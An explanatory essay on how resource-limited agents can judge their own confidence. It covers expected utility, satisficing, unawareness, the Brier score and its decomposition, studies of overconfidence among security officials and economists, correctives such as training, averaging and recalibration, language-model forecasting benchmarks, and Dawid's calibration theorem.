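# Calibration, unforeseen risks and the value of information for resource-limited agents

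## What is a resource-limited agent, and when is its confidence right?

A resource-limited agent (or bounded agent) is a decision-maker with limited time, memory, computing power, data and imagination. People, firms, governments and computer programs are all examples. Such an agent has to judge how far to trust its own estimates and how much time and money to spend on improving them. It also has to prepare for events it has not imagined. Decision theorists, statisticians, psychologists, philosophers and weather forecasters have all worked on parts of this problem, and most of them start from the same model of an agent with no limits.

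### The agent without limits

A traveller can get to her train by bus for €2 or by taxi for €20. The taxi always gets there in time. If the bus runs late, she misses the train and has to buy a new ticket for €60, and she thinks this happens about one day in five. That 20% is her credence, her degree of belief expressed as a probability. To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If she measures value in money, the bus has an expected cost of €2 plus 20% of €60, or €14. This is less than the €20 taxi fare, so she should take the bus.

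At the stop she finds a crowd. A crowd like that gathers on 60% of the days when the bus is late and on 10% of the days when it is on time. To update with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising credences on evidence, she multiplies her credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. "Late" gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and "on time" gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so her credence that the bus is late rises to 0.12/0.20, or 60%. The expected cost of the bus is now €38, so she should take the taxi.

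The ideal Bayesian agent does this for everything. It considers every hypothesis, assigns a probability to every possible piece of evidence under each one, and calculates instantly without using any resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry describes a similar agent from economics, *homo economicus*, who has complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to work out which is best.

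Part of the ideal's appeal comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem assumes that an agent can rank any two gambles and that its rankings never run in a circle. It also assumes that for any gamble ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one never reverses the agent's preference between them. It shows that such an agent's choices maximise expected utility for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. These conditions require the agent's preferences to be consistent, but the theorem takes the probabilities as given, so an agent whose probabilities are badly wrong can satisfy all of them.

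The ideal also includes logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to build the theory, illustrated the problem with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π (the passage is reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, but he suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

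### Simon's proposal

Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who coined the term "bounded rationality", came to the problem from public administration. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), recalls a field study of playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The two agencies that ran the playgrounds agreed on their purpose but quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. Simon had learned from his economics books that the managers should compare the return on the last dollar spent on each. They did not do so "because, intellectually, they couldn't". Nobody had any way of measuring those returns.

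Two decades later, Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that the classical picture requires an agent to specify every possible outcome exactly (which leaves no room for "unanticipated consequences"), rank all of them consistently, and attach a definite probability to each. He found no evidence that anybody performs these computations in a choice of any complexity. He proposed replacing this "global rationality" with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have.

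Simon called the best-known version satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, searches through options one at a time, and takes the first that meets the level. For example, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer at or above it, without working out the probability of every possible later offer. This can greatly reduce the computation needed. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. He cut the lines to examine in two such positions to fewer than 100 by looking only for clearly winning positions and then testing the opponent's replies.

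An economist can object that this is ordinary maximisation with the cost of search included. George Stigler treated search this way in 1961, with a buyer of a second-hand car who searches until the cost of one more search equals its expected return. Simon granted that the two accounts can coincide, and had shown this himself. But he replied that Stigler's agent has to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation that was already too complex for it to calculate. This reply seems right, but it leaves open where the aspiration level should be. Simon held that aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce, which explains how the level changes but not whether it was sensible to begin with.

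The ideal agent can still serve as a standard. Expected utility can measure how good a decision is even when a limited agent uses a less demanding procedure to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to arithmetic, where Peano's axioms are the standard for a correct sum but no teacher would use them to show a child how to add. The open question is which procedures come close enough to maximizing expected utility.

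### Three shortfalls, and how they feed each other

In his Nobel lecture, Simon listed three ways real agents fall short of omniscience: they do not know all the alternatives, they are uncertain about outside events, and they cannot calculate all the consequences. A slightly different division is more useful for questions about confidence.

A limited agent's estimates contain errors that it cannot see. The traveller's "one day in five" may rest on a dozen remembered mornings, two of which she remembers because she missed a train. If she could tell which way the figure was off, she would already have corrected it. Feeling certain doesn't help much either. Knight (1921) observed in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that people's confidence in their judgments is largely independent of how good those judgments are.

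The agent's list of hypotheses is also incomplete. In the calculation above, the taxi arrived in time every day. The traveller never considered that a marathon might close the bridge, so the calculation left that possibility out, and more careful arithmetic would not have corrected the omission.

Gathering information and thinking take time or money. A live timetable takes a minute to look up, a consultant charges by the hour, and a computer that spends longer on one problem has less time for the next.

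To discuss missing hypotheses, we need to distinguish risk, Knightian uncertainty and unawareness. Knight used "risk" for cases in which the agent knows the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fire insurance. An agent faces Knightian uncertainty when its situation is so nearly unique that it has no such group to rely on, and on some views it then has no definite probability to use. An agent is unaware of a possibility when it has not conceived of it, which differs from giving it a credence of zero. Someone who is certain that a firm is honest has the idea of fraud and will bet against it, whereas someone who is unaware of fraud has no attitude to it either way. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2013) characterises this difference in terms of behaviour, treating an agent as unaware of an event when neither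 the event nor its negation carries any weight in its preferences.

These shortfalls make each other worse. An agent with unlimited time and computation would check everything. A limited agent has to choose what to check, and its main guide is its own confidence, which may be wrong. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, gives an example in a 2025 guide to calibration. Someone who vaguely thinks a meeting is at three will check the calendar and learn in time that it is at two, while someone who is sure it is at three won't check.

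The philosopher Wesley Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, describes an investor who is overconfident because he is missing a hypothesis. The investor believes he knows that a firm is profitable, when in fact it is losing money and hiding the loss by fraud. He understands what it would be for the firm to be unprofitable, but he has no conception of this sophisticated type of fraud. If somebody pointed it out, he would realise that none of his due diligence had ruled it out.

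Some invented numbers show how the error grows. Let the investor start with a credence of 90% in a real profit and 10% in an honest loss. He reads the accounts, which show a profit. An honest loss would have shown up there, so Bayes' rule takes him to 100%. A second investor starts with 85% for a real profit, 10% for an honest loss and 5% for fraud (for simplicity, fraud that always produces clean accounts). The same accounts take her to about 94% for a real profit, and her credence in fraud goes up slightly, to nearly 6%. The first investor's credences had to sum to 1 over a list that was too short, so the share that belonged to fraud went to the hypotheses he did have. (Whether an agent can set some credence aside for a "catch-all" hypothesis, that the truth is something not on its list, is a hard question of its own.)

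His investigation made him worse off. Now that he is 100% confident, he has no reason to pay an auditor, since information has no value to an agent that is already certain. He also has no reason to hedge by spreading his money over several firms.

A resource-limited agent needs high confidence where it is usually right and low confidence where it is often wrong. It should not doubt everything, because its time is limited and an agent that never trusts its memory would spend hours rereading its calendar.

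### Calibration and the Brier score

This property is called calibration. An agent is calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 80% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability. It is overconfident if its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1, or its ranges narrower, than the results justify. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that overconfidence is much more common than underconfidence. Calibration is measured over many claims, so a single false claim to which an agent gave 80% is little evidence that the agent is poorly calibrated.

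The usual way of grading such a record comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, was worried that forecasters study the grading system instead of the weather. If the grades favour bold forecasts, or cautious ones, a forecaster who wants good grades will say something other than what he believes. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that removes the temptation. In its common modern form the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Brier added up the gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his own figures are twice as large.)

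Suppose an agent gives 90% to each of ten claims, and six of them are true. Each true claim has a squared error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each false one has 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the agent had given each claim 60%, the errors would have been 0.16 and 0.36, for an average of 0.24. Even an agent that knew nothing and said 50% every time would have done better than the overconfident one, with an average of 0.25. Ten claims is a small sample, and eight true ones would have been unremarkable. But if each claim really had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the rest, six or fewer would be true in only about one in eighty such sets, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the result.

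The Brier score is an example of a proper scoring rule, one under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true credence. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Let *p* be the forecaster's credence and *q* the probability it states. Its expected penalty is

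*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the term before it is zero only when *q* = *p*, so reporting *p* minimizes the expected penalty. This works because the gap is squared. If the penalty were the absolute gap between forecast and result, a forecaster with a credence of 60% could lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.40 by claiming to be certain.

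The same algebra splits the example's score of 0.33 into two parts. The agent stated a probability of 0.9 but only 0.6 of the claims came true, which adds 0.09 for miscalibration. The other 0.24 would remain even if the stated probability matched the frequency. To score below 0.24, the agent would have to tell the true claims from the false ones. If it could pick out five claims that deserve 80% (four of them true) and five that deserve 40% (two of them true), it would still be calibrated and would score 0.20. How low a score can go also depends on the subject, and Gneiting and Raftery caution against comparing scores directly across different sets of questions, since some things are easier to predict.

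A calibrated forecaster can therefore be nearly useless. In Brier's example, it rained on three of the ten occasions forecast. Someone who knew only the long-run frequency of rain would say 30% every time. That forecaster would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.21 on the modern Brier scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts in the example, which varied with the weather, scored about 0.10.

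*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) uses a simulation to show that a calibrated forecast can leave out useful information. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number to represent the state of the atmosphere, then an outcome scattered around that number. One forecaster saw the state and used it. Another ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. A standard calibration check did not distinguish the two, although the second forecaster's ranges were about 1.4 times as wide. The paper calls the concentration of a forecast its sharpness, and recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

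If the traveller says "20%" every morning, she is calibrated, always takes the bus, and pays €14 a day on average. If she looks at the stop first, she says 60% on the one day in five when there is a crowd and 10% on the other days. She is still calibrated, but she now takes the taxi on the crowded days, and her average cost falls to €10.40.

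## How overconfident are forecasters, and what corrects it?

A forecaster can get a bad Brier score by being overconfident or by knowing little about the subject. An overconfident forecaster can improve at once by stating less extreme probabilities, but one who knows little has to learn more about the subject. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the score that separates these two causes.

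### Splitting the score

Put all the forecasts that share a stated probability into one group. For group *k*, let *p*ₖ be that probability, *q*ₖ the fraction of the claims that came true, and *w*ₖ the group's share of all the forecasts. Let *ȳ* be the fraction that came true overall. By the same algebra as in the ten-claim example, the average squared error within a group is (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² + *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ). The derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) needs only one more step: the average of *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ) over the groups equals *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*) minus the variance of the *q*ₖ. The result is

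Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*).

Forecasters call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so the name is confusing, because a high value is bad. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates claims that are likely to be true from claims that are not, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the claims are true.

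The agent in the earlier example gave 90% to ten claims, of which six were true. Its score is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33. The resolution is zero because the agent gave every claim the same probability, which puts them all in one group. The better-informed agent, which gave 80% to five of the claims and 40% to the other five, scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20.

Small samples inflate the reliability term because *p* and *q* can differ by chance alone. If a perfectly calibrated agent made ten claims at 90% confidence, its reliability term would still be 0.009 on average.

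Most of the correctives below either reduce the reliability term or raise resolution, and it helps to know which.

### National security officials

The largest public collection of probability judgments by security officials comes from a survey at four staff colleges in Canada, Norway, Italy and the United States. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Jeffrey Friedman, 2025) reports the answers of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, collected between 2015 and 2023. Each participant estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most of the statements were about present facts (for example, that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined), so Friedman could score them immediately. About 2,500 judgments were forecasts, which he scored later. In most cohorts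 more than 90% of the students took part, which limits self-selection.

When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time (57% counting only numerical answers). At 80% the figure was 55%, and at 95% it was 62%. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything. They did have some knowledge, since the statements to which they gave higher probabilities were true more often. But only 57% of the statements they rated 90% likely were true. Their average squared error on those statements was about 0.354, of which 0.109 came from the gap between 90% and 57%. If they had said 57%, the error would have been about 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Friedman calculates that 96% of the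 officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

The errors were also lopsided. Statements the officials rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 percentage points, while the gap for statements rated 90% likely was 33 points. The officials seemed more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones. However, this pattern could have been an accident of wording, for instance if Friedman had happened to write too many plausible falsehoods, so he ran an experiment. Half the participants estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should sum to about 100%. Across 280 such questions, they summed to 110% on average, and to more than 100% on 244 of the questions.

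Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with what they are asked about. Either way, the effect is fairly small. An excess of 10 points over two versions is 5 points per answer, which is close to half the difference between the 33-point and 22-point gaps (5.5 points). A leaning towards "true" can therefore account for perhaps 5 of the 33 points at the top of the scale, and most of the remainder is overconfidence in both directions.

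Officials were overconfident even when they expressed uncertainty in words, as they usually do, which suggests that confusion about percentages was not the cause. When Friedman had some of them answer with the phrases that American intelligence agencies use, statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. Overconfidence was also somewhat larger for forecasts than for facts, although he could not make the two sets of questions equally difficult.

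The survey's main weakness is that people answer a questionnaire faster than they write an intelligence report. Friedman reviews studies of real reports, which have mixed results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that American estimates about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and improved over time. Review by colleagues may remove much of the overconfidence that individuals start with, and in Canada it may have overcorrected. The survey measures officials' intuitions, which matter most when they have to decide quickly.

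### Professional economists

Professional economic forecasters take more time over their answers and see the results. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists assign probabilities to ranges of possible values for quantities such as growth and inflation. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Campbell and Moore, 2024) analysed 16,559 of these forecasts. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident that they were right, but they were right 23% of the time. An earlier conference version, with a smaller sample, found that they were right 28% of the time. The size of the gap depends on which forecasts are included, but it is large in both versions.

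A forecaster may be too sure on average and still know when to be less sure than usual. In *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), the New York Fed economist Marco Del Negro and two co-authors use the same survey to test whether forecasters know this. They compared the width of each forecaster's stated distribution with the size of the error that followed, for forecasts from 1982 to 2022. If stated uncertainty tracks real uncertainty, a forecaster who reports 50% more uncertainty should make errors about 50% larger, which would give a coefficient of 1 in their regression. A coefficient of 0 would mean that stated uncertainty does not help predict the size of the errors.

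For output growth, the coefficient was indistinguishable from 0 at horizons beyond five quarters and indistinguishable from 1 at three quarters or less. For inflation, it was between 0.2 and 0.5 at the longer horizons and also rose towards 1 as the horizon shortened. At long horizons, forecasters who were more certain than their colleagues were hardly more accurate, and forecasters who became more certain over time did not become more accurate. The improvement at shorter horizons must be partly because the questions get easier, since they concern growth and inflation over a calendar year, and by the fourth quarter much of that year has already happened.

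Del Negro's result shows that more than a year ahead, a forecaster's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of his forecasts to trust. This is a problem for a limited agent, which uses its confidence to decide what to check. The regression does not quite show that forecasters are overconfident at long horizons and not at short ones, because a forecaster whose ranges were always half as wide as they should be would be badly overconfident and would still get a coefficient of 1.

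### Does the gap show a mistake?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023) that a perfectly rational person can be expected to look miscalibrated on some tests. He concludes that a gap between confidence and accuracy often isn't evidence of irrationality, although psychologists usually treat it that way.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of quiz, and the person taking one can't tell which kind it is. The answers she considers 80% likely are right 90% of the time on the ordinary kind and 70% of the time on the tricky kind. Over all quizzes her 80% is exactly correct, and she can't do better. But a psychologist who gives her a tricky quiz will conclude that she is overconfident, and one who gives her an ordinary quiz will conclude the opposite. Psychologists have often found that people look overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident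 on easy ones, which they call the hard–easy effect. Dorst proposes first working out how far a rational person's answers would depart from calibration on the test in question, and then asking whether real people depart further.

The way in which researchers choose questions can have the same effect. If a quizmaster likes questions with surprising answers, he will pick out the cases in which sensible reasoning fails. Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting tested this in *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991). They asked German students which of two cities was larger, and drew the pairs at random from a list of all the large cities in their country. The overconfidence that the students had shown on a general-knowledge quiz disappeared. (An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate also selects for errors, which causes disappointments of another sort.)

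This objection has some force against Friedman's headline figure, because he wrote the questions himself and had reason to prefer ones that were neither obvious nor obscure. All nineteen cohorts were overconfident, but they were not independent tests, since they all answered his questions. Even the success of his training fits Dorst's account. Before answering, the trained officials learned that people like them had done badly on similar surveys, and a rational person would use that evidence to judge how difficult the questions were.

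Two of Friedman's results are harder to explain away. The first comes from the paired questions. However hard it is to compare Boko Haram with ISIS, a rational group's probabilities for the two opposite claims should sum to 100%. The officials may have taken the question itself as a hint, but then they were treating a survey as a source of intelligence. The second result is that more than a quarter of the answers of 0% or 100% were wrong. Selecting tricky questions can't explain this, because people who claimed certainty only where it was justified would make almost no such mistakes on any questions. Some officials may have rounded 98% to 100%, but that would explain an error rate of only about 2%.

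The economists' record is hard to blame on trick questions, because the survey covers much the same quantities in every round. But hundreds of forecasts can be about the same year, and a single unexpected recession makes nearly all of them wrong together. The 16,559 forecasts therefore contain far fewer independent outcomes. I doubt this explains all of a 30-point gap in a survey that goes back to 1968, since forecasters who saw surprises that often should have widened their ranges.

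So Dorst is right that the gap alone doesn't prove irrationality, and some of the measured overconfidence probably comes from the questions. But for an agent that wants to correct itself, whether the gap will recur matters more than whether it is a fault. If the next questions resemble the last ones, the agent should lower its confidence even if its past confidence was reasonable. Otherwise, the correction may do harm. For example, someone who learned from trick quizzes to turn every 80% into 60% would be underconfident when asked which of two German cities is larger.

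### Feedback and training

Friedman thinks overconfidence persists partly because officials almost never see their scores. Every cohort told him the idea of collecting such data was new to them. Without a record, people can take credit for the judgments that worked out and find excuses for the others, as Philip Tetlock found among political experts. In calibration training, the usual remedy, people make estimates, see how accurate they were, and are tested again.

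Friedman could survey each official only once, so he tried a shorter intervention. At the start of the survey, 689 randomly chosen participants read that earlier officials had been overconfident, saw a graph of the results, and learned that nearly everyone would have scored better with less certainty. They spent an average of two minutes on this. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 participants who did not see the material, an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation.

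Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution. The trained officials' answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 in the control group. We would expect the training to work this way, by reducing the reliability term, because the officials learned nothing about NATO or ISIS in two minutes. They were still not nearly cautious enough, since their score of 0.274 was worse than the 0.25 they could have had by answering 50% every time.

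The experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. Reading a warning immediately before a test may only make people cautious for a short time, and Friedman proposes repeated surveys to find out. The advice also only makes people more cautious, so it would worsen the forecasts of the Canadian analysts who were already too timid.

Better evidence on duration comes from forecasting tournaments. In the Good Judgment Project, which the American intelligence community sponsored, thousands of volunteers made nearly a million forecasts about world politics. They were less overconfident than Friedman's officials to begin with, and events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016) compared volunteers randomly assigned an online training module with volunteers who weren't. The module took less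 than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of four yearly tournaments. Friedman's two minutes of training improved scores by about 6%, but from a much worse starting point.

Each tournament ran for months, so the benefit clearly lasted beyond the training. The result shows little more about whether gains last, because the volunteers in both groups kept making forecasts and seeing their scores. An office that trains its staff once and never scores them cannot count on the same benefit. The module also taught several skills together, including how to find comparable cases and how to average opinions, and Chang and colleagues could not say which of them produced the benefit.

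### Listing what one does not know

A general warning lowers all of an agent's probabilities, including those that were already well calibrated. In *Known Unknowns* (2017), Daniel Walters, Philip Fernbach and colleagues tested a more selective method. They suspected that people base their confidence on the evidence they have and overlook the evidence they lack.

In the first experiment by Walters and colleagues, people answered trivia questions with two possible answers, wrote down what they were thinking, and estimated the probability that they were right. Those who thought more about what they didn't know were less overconfident. This could be because careful people tend both to consider unknowns and to be less overconfident, so in two further experiments the researchers told participants to list unknowns before giving their confidence. This reduced overconfidence substantially, and by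 more than having participants think of reasons why the other answer might be right. Confidence fell on subjects where people had been too sure and stayed about the same where they had been well calibrated or too cautious.

The selectivity makes sense because a person who knows a subject well will find little to put on the list, while someone who is guessing will find more to add quickly. The exercise therefore barely affects the person who knows the subject.

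The method might even have helped the investor from the earlier example, who had never imagined the kind of fraud that was hiding his firm's losses. He could still have written "I don't know whether anyone outside the firm has checked these accounts" on his list, and that might have kept him from reaching 100%. But trivia questions are very different from investment decisions, and an agent can list only the gaps it can notice.

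Friedman recommends the related habit of dividing one's probability among several explanations instead of rating a single one. In 2002 American analysts asked whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, and concluded that it was, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. There was evidence for rockets at the time, and an analyst who had to divide 100% among centrifuges, rockets and other uses would have had to estimate the probability of rockets.

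### Base rates

A builder thinks he has an 80% chance of finishing a kitchen by June. He has a plan, the materials are on order, and he can picture each step. But he finished eight of his last twenty kitchens on time. This 40% base rate includes the effects of late deliveries, illness and hidden damp, which his plan does not include. He should start from 40% and adjust for whatever is special about this job.

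This correction needs no theory of what usually goes wrong, so it is useful to an agent with little time or imagination. The difficulty is choosing which past cases to use, because a small group gives a noisy frequency and a large one may hide a difference that matters. If only three of the twenty kitchens were in old houses, and this house is old, the builder has to choose between three closely relevant cases and twenty less relevant ones.

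In Friedman's training, each official learned how often people like him were right when they felt 90% sure. This figure can be seen as a base rate for the forecaster himself. An official who believes he is better than his colleagues may ignore it, and would then need to see his own record.

### Averaging

When several forecasters answer the same question, the squared error of their average forecast is never larger than the average of their squared errors. The difference equals the variance of their forecasts, whatever the outcome. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their average forecast is 60%, which has a squared error of 0.16. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of the three forecasts, and it would have been the same if the event had not happened.

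This guarantee is relative to the typical member of the group, and the best member may still beat the average forecast. If all three forecasters read the same newspaper and give the event 90%, the variance is zero, so averaging brings no benefit. Friedman notes that discussion among like-minded people can make their views more extreme, so it is better to collect the estimates before anyone talks.

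Collective forecasts can be well calibrated when there are enough independent forecasters. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the collective forecasts implied, over horizons from hours to years. In some areas with serious consequences, though, the forecasts were consistently too high or too low. Good calibration over the whole sample can hide these biases, because other areas dilute them or have opposite biases that offset them.

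Averaging forecasts can also produce underconfidence. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with all three pieces of evidence would multiply together the three odds of 7 to 3 and arrive at about 93%. So the right way to combine forecasts depends on whether the forecasters share their information. Moving the average toward 50% helps if they are all overconfident in the same way, but it should move away from 50% if each has different evidence.

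### Statistical recalibration

An agent with a long enough record of forecasts can correct its new ones without changing how it makes them. It compares its past probabilities with how often the events happened, fits a curve to the results, and uses the curve to adjust each new probability.

A common choice is a straight line in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. Log-odds are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Friedman's officials were right 57% of the time at 90%, and the statements that they put at 10% were true 32% of the time. The line through those two points is

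corrected log-odds = 0.24 × stated log-odds − 0.24.

The multiplier of 0.24 measures the officials' overconfidence. Their log-odds were about four times as large as they should have been. The subtraction of 0.24 corrects their leaning towards "true". As a rough check, we can apply the line to probabilities that weren't used to fit it. It turns 95% into 61%, where the observed figure was 62%, and 80% into 52%, where it was 55%, so the multiplier and the subtraction together describe most of the officials' miscalibration.

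Recalibration of this kind keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can remove nearly all of the reliability term but adds nothing to resolution. An official whose 90% becomes 57% has an honest number that is not much use for deciding anything. The curve also goes out of date. It describes one group of people on one type of question, and applying it to the Canadian analysts would have flattened forecasts that needed to be bolder. (Some algorithms come with a mathematical guarantee of calibration in the long run, which a fitted curve does not have.)

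### Language models as forecasters

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now forecast about as accurately as expert humans on some sets of questions. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from those predictions to score them on newer questions. Good Judgment, the firm that employs the superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with old human forecasts. The firm has an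 obvious interest in the result, but the institute concedes that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has humans and programs answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters in summer 2026 were still human. A team of all 274 programs trailed the professionals by 12 points, so averaging did not make up for the weaker programs. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that programs came first, second and fifth in the separate Metaculus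 Cup in September 2026.

These contests measure overall accuracy, and a system can do well in them even if its probabilities are somewhat off. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests confidence more directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered the most questions correctly (82.7%), but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score (0.103). The benchmark uses the Brier score to measure calibration, although resolution also affects it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles, but models tended to be underconfident on questions whose answers nobody could know, assigning a 25% chance of being right and being right considerably more often.

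Developers can use a proper scoring rule to train a model as well as to grade it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, using GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, and 7,076 questions about news events. The model produced eight forecasts for each question, and training made the ones that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The researchers repeated the training with five scoring rules and tested the results on 965 new questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened, taken over ten bands of probability.

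| Scoring rule used in training | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.110 | 0.186 |
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 |

For comparison, only 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who knew that and nothing else would have scored 0.204.

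The five rules led to different results after 200 training steps, though they might be expected to converge with unlimited training, since all of them give their best expected score to an honest forecast. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Beta(8,8) is sensitive mainly to errors near 50% and changes little between, say, 5% and 15%. Most of the events did not happen, so many of the right forecasts must have been low probabilities, which may be why Beta(8,8) did so little for calibration. Turtel and colleagues used one model and, in the main comparison, one training run per rule, so the small differences in the table could be noise.

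Good calibration on news questions may not carry over to other subjects. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration under changed conditions among the field's open problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports an extreme case. A model chose 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimated its chances of settling each one. Its estimates averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.093 it would have received for estimating 10% every time. Yet when a conjecture it solved was compared with one it failed to solve, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. A mathematician with a limited computing budget could therefore have used the estimates to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to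 judge how likely the model was to solve them.

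## Can an agent guarantee that it is calibrated?

A recalibration curve works only while new forecasts go wrong in the same way as the old ones. An agent might want a forecasting method that ends up calibrated whatever happens. Whether such a method exists depends on what the agent has to keep secret and how long it can wait.

### Dawid's theorem

A Bayesian agent seems to have a guarantee that it is calibrated. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid considers a forecaster who announces a probability of rain for the next day, sees whether it rains, and repeats this forever. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability and he updates them on everything he learns.

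Suppose a critic picks an infinite set of days, deciding whether to include each day before seeing its weather. Dawid proved that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to his average forecast on those days and the proportion of rainy days converging. For example, the critic could choose all the days with a forecast of about 30%. The forecaster is certain that it will rain on about 30% of them, and the same holds for every other forecast, so he is certain that he is calibrated.

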